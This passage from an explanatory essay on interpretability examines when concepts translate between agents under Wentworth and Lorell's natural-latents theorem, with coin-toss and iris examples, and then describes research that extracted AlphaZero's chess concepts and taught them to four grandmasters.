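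If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, his variable and Alice's determine each other, so they match one to one. The machine is not a natural latent, so Bob is guaranteed to be able to translate into Alice's terms, but Alice is not guaranteed a way to express "machine 7".

Wentworth and Lorell also work through a case in which redundancy holds only approximately. Carol tosses a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. She notes which side came up more often in 1,000 tosses, then does the same for another 1,000. The bias makes the batches independent, and both batches usually have the same majority. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where a fair toss has 1 bit. Most of this comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. If ε_med and ε_red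 are the errors in the two conditions, anyone who knows the bias has at most

ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

of uncertainty about the majority. The translation doesn't work in reverse. Someone who knows only that heads won can't tell a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9, so the majority is not a natural latent.

An earlier post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, tested the idea on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. The same program sorted the flowers into groups twice, from different starting points. Knowing a flower's group in one run reduced the uncertainty about its group in the other from 1.57 bits to about 0.22. The two runs therefore found roughly the same categories, but the test was small and compared two runs of the same method.

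### What the guarantee covers for a model trained on text

People see, touch and taste things that a text-only model never receives. The theorem allows for this, because the agents have to agree only about X₁ and X₂, which could both be pieces of text. But their predictions about X₁ and X₂ must match exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for differences between the agents' predictions. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two agents make nearly the same predictions and still have natural latents that don't match. No person assigns probabilities to text exactly as a language model does, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a person and a model, and at most suggests which concepts are likely to translate between them.

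Either half of a long article is usually enough to identify the article's language and general subject. The first part of the proof needs only redundancy from the person's concept and mediation from the model's variable, so a variable that accounts for everything the two halves have in common also determines the language and subject. This fits the finding that NLA descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, although flaws in the NLAs could also explain that finding.

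The guarantee doesn't cover a date that appears in only one sentence, because the other half of the article doesn't reveal it. It covers the smell of coffee only as far as the smell shows in how people write about coffee. It also doesn't cover many concepts that matter for judging whether a model is safe. A liar and an honest but mistaken witness can write the same statement, so nobody can tell from the statement alone whether it is a lie. A model might still have the concept of a lie, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

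The agents also have to divide their observations into the same parts. Two distant portions of a gas in a sealed container have the same temperature and are otherwise nearly independent, so temperature is close to a natural latent for anyone who can measure both. A text-only model has only reports about gases, so its concept of temperature has to come from what those reports have in common.

Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that a function from one variable to the other exists. That function could be as complicated as the alignment maps that fit any algorithm to any network, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to find out which words go with which variables. A match also doesn't determine what the variables refer to, as the identical models on Earth and Twin Earth show.

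### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People and chess programs work from the same board positions. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. The overlap may be limited, however. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may encode different concepts, or they may encode the human ones in a form the test missed.

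Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the activations z⁺ along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with the activations z⁻ along worse lines. They then searched for a vector v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

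v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. In some cases they reversed the inequality, to find things that AlphaZero was avoiding.

The researchers tested whether each of these vectors could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the vector, then checked whether it played better in new positions of the same type. This test eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. The researchers also discarded any vector that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

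Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts and saw 36–48 puzzles in total. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

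| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had four players and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores may have risen because some of the new puzzles were easier, or because the players learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the particular concepts. The researchers had ruled out a similar explanation for the weaker version of AlphaZero by comparing it with a copy trained on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

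In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them. The researchers say it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with another that illustrates the same vector, and that a truly new concept might need a new term.

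The grandmasters could learn the concepts without terms or definitions by practising on examples and testing themselves on new positions. The board position determined what each example was about, and AlphaZero had developed its preferences by winning and losing under the same rules the players used. The players' answers were marked against AlphaZero's choices, so the reason to think they learned something true about chess is that AlphaZero plays it well. A researcher could use examples in the same way to teach people a language model's concept of a misleading reply, but no agreed rules determine which replies are misleading.
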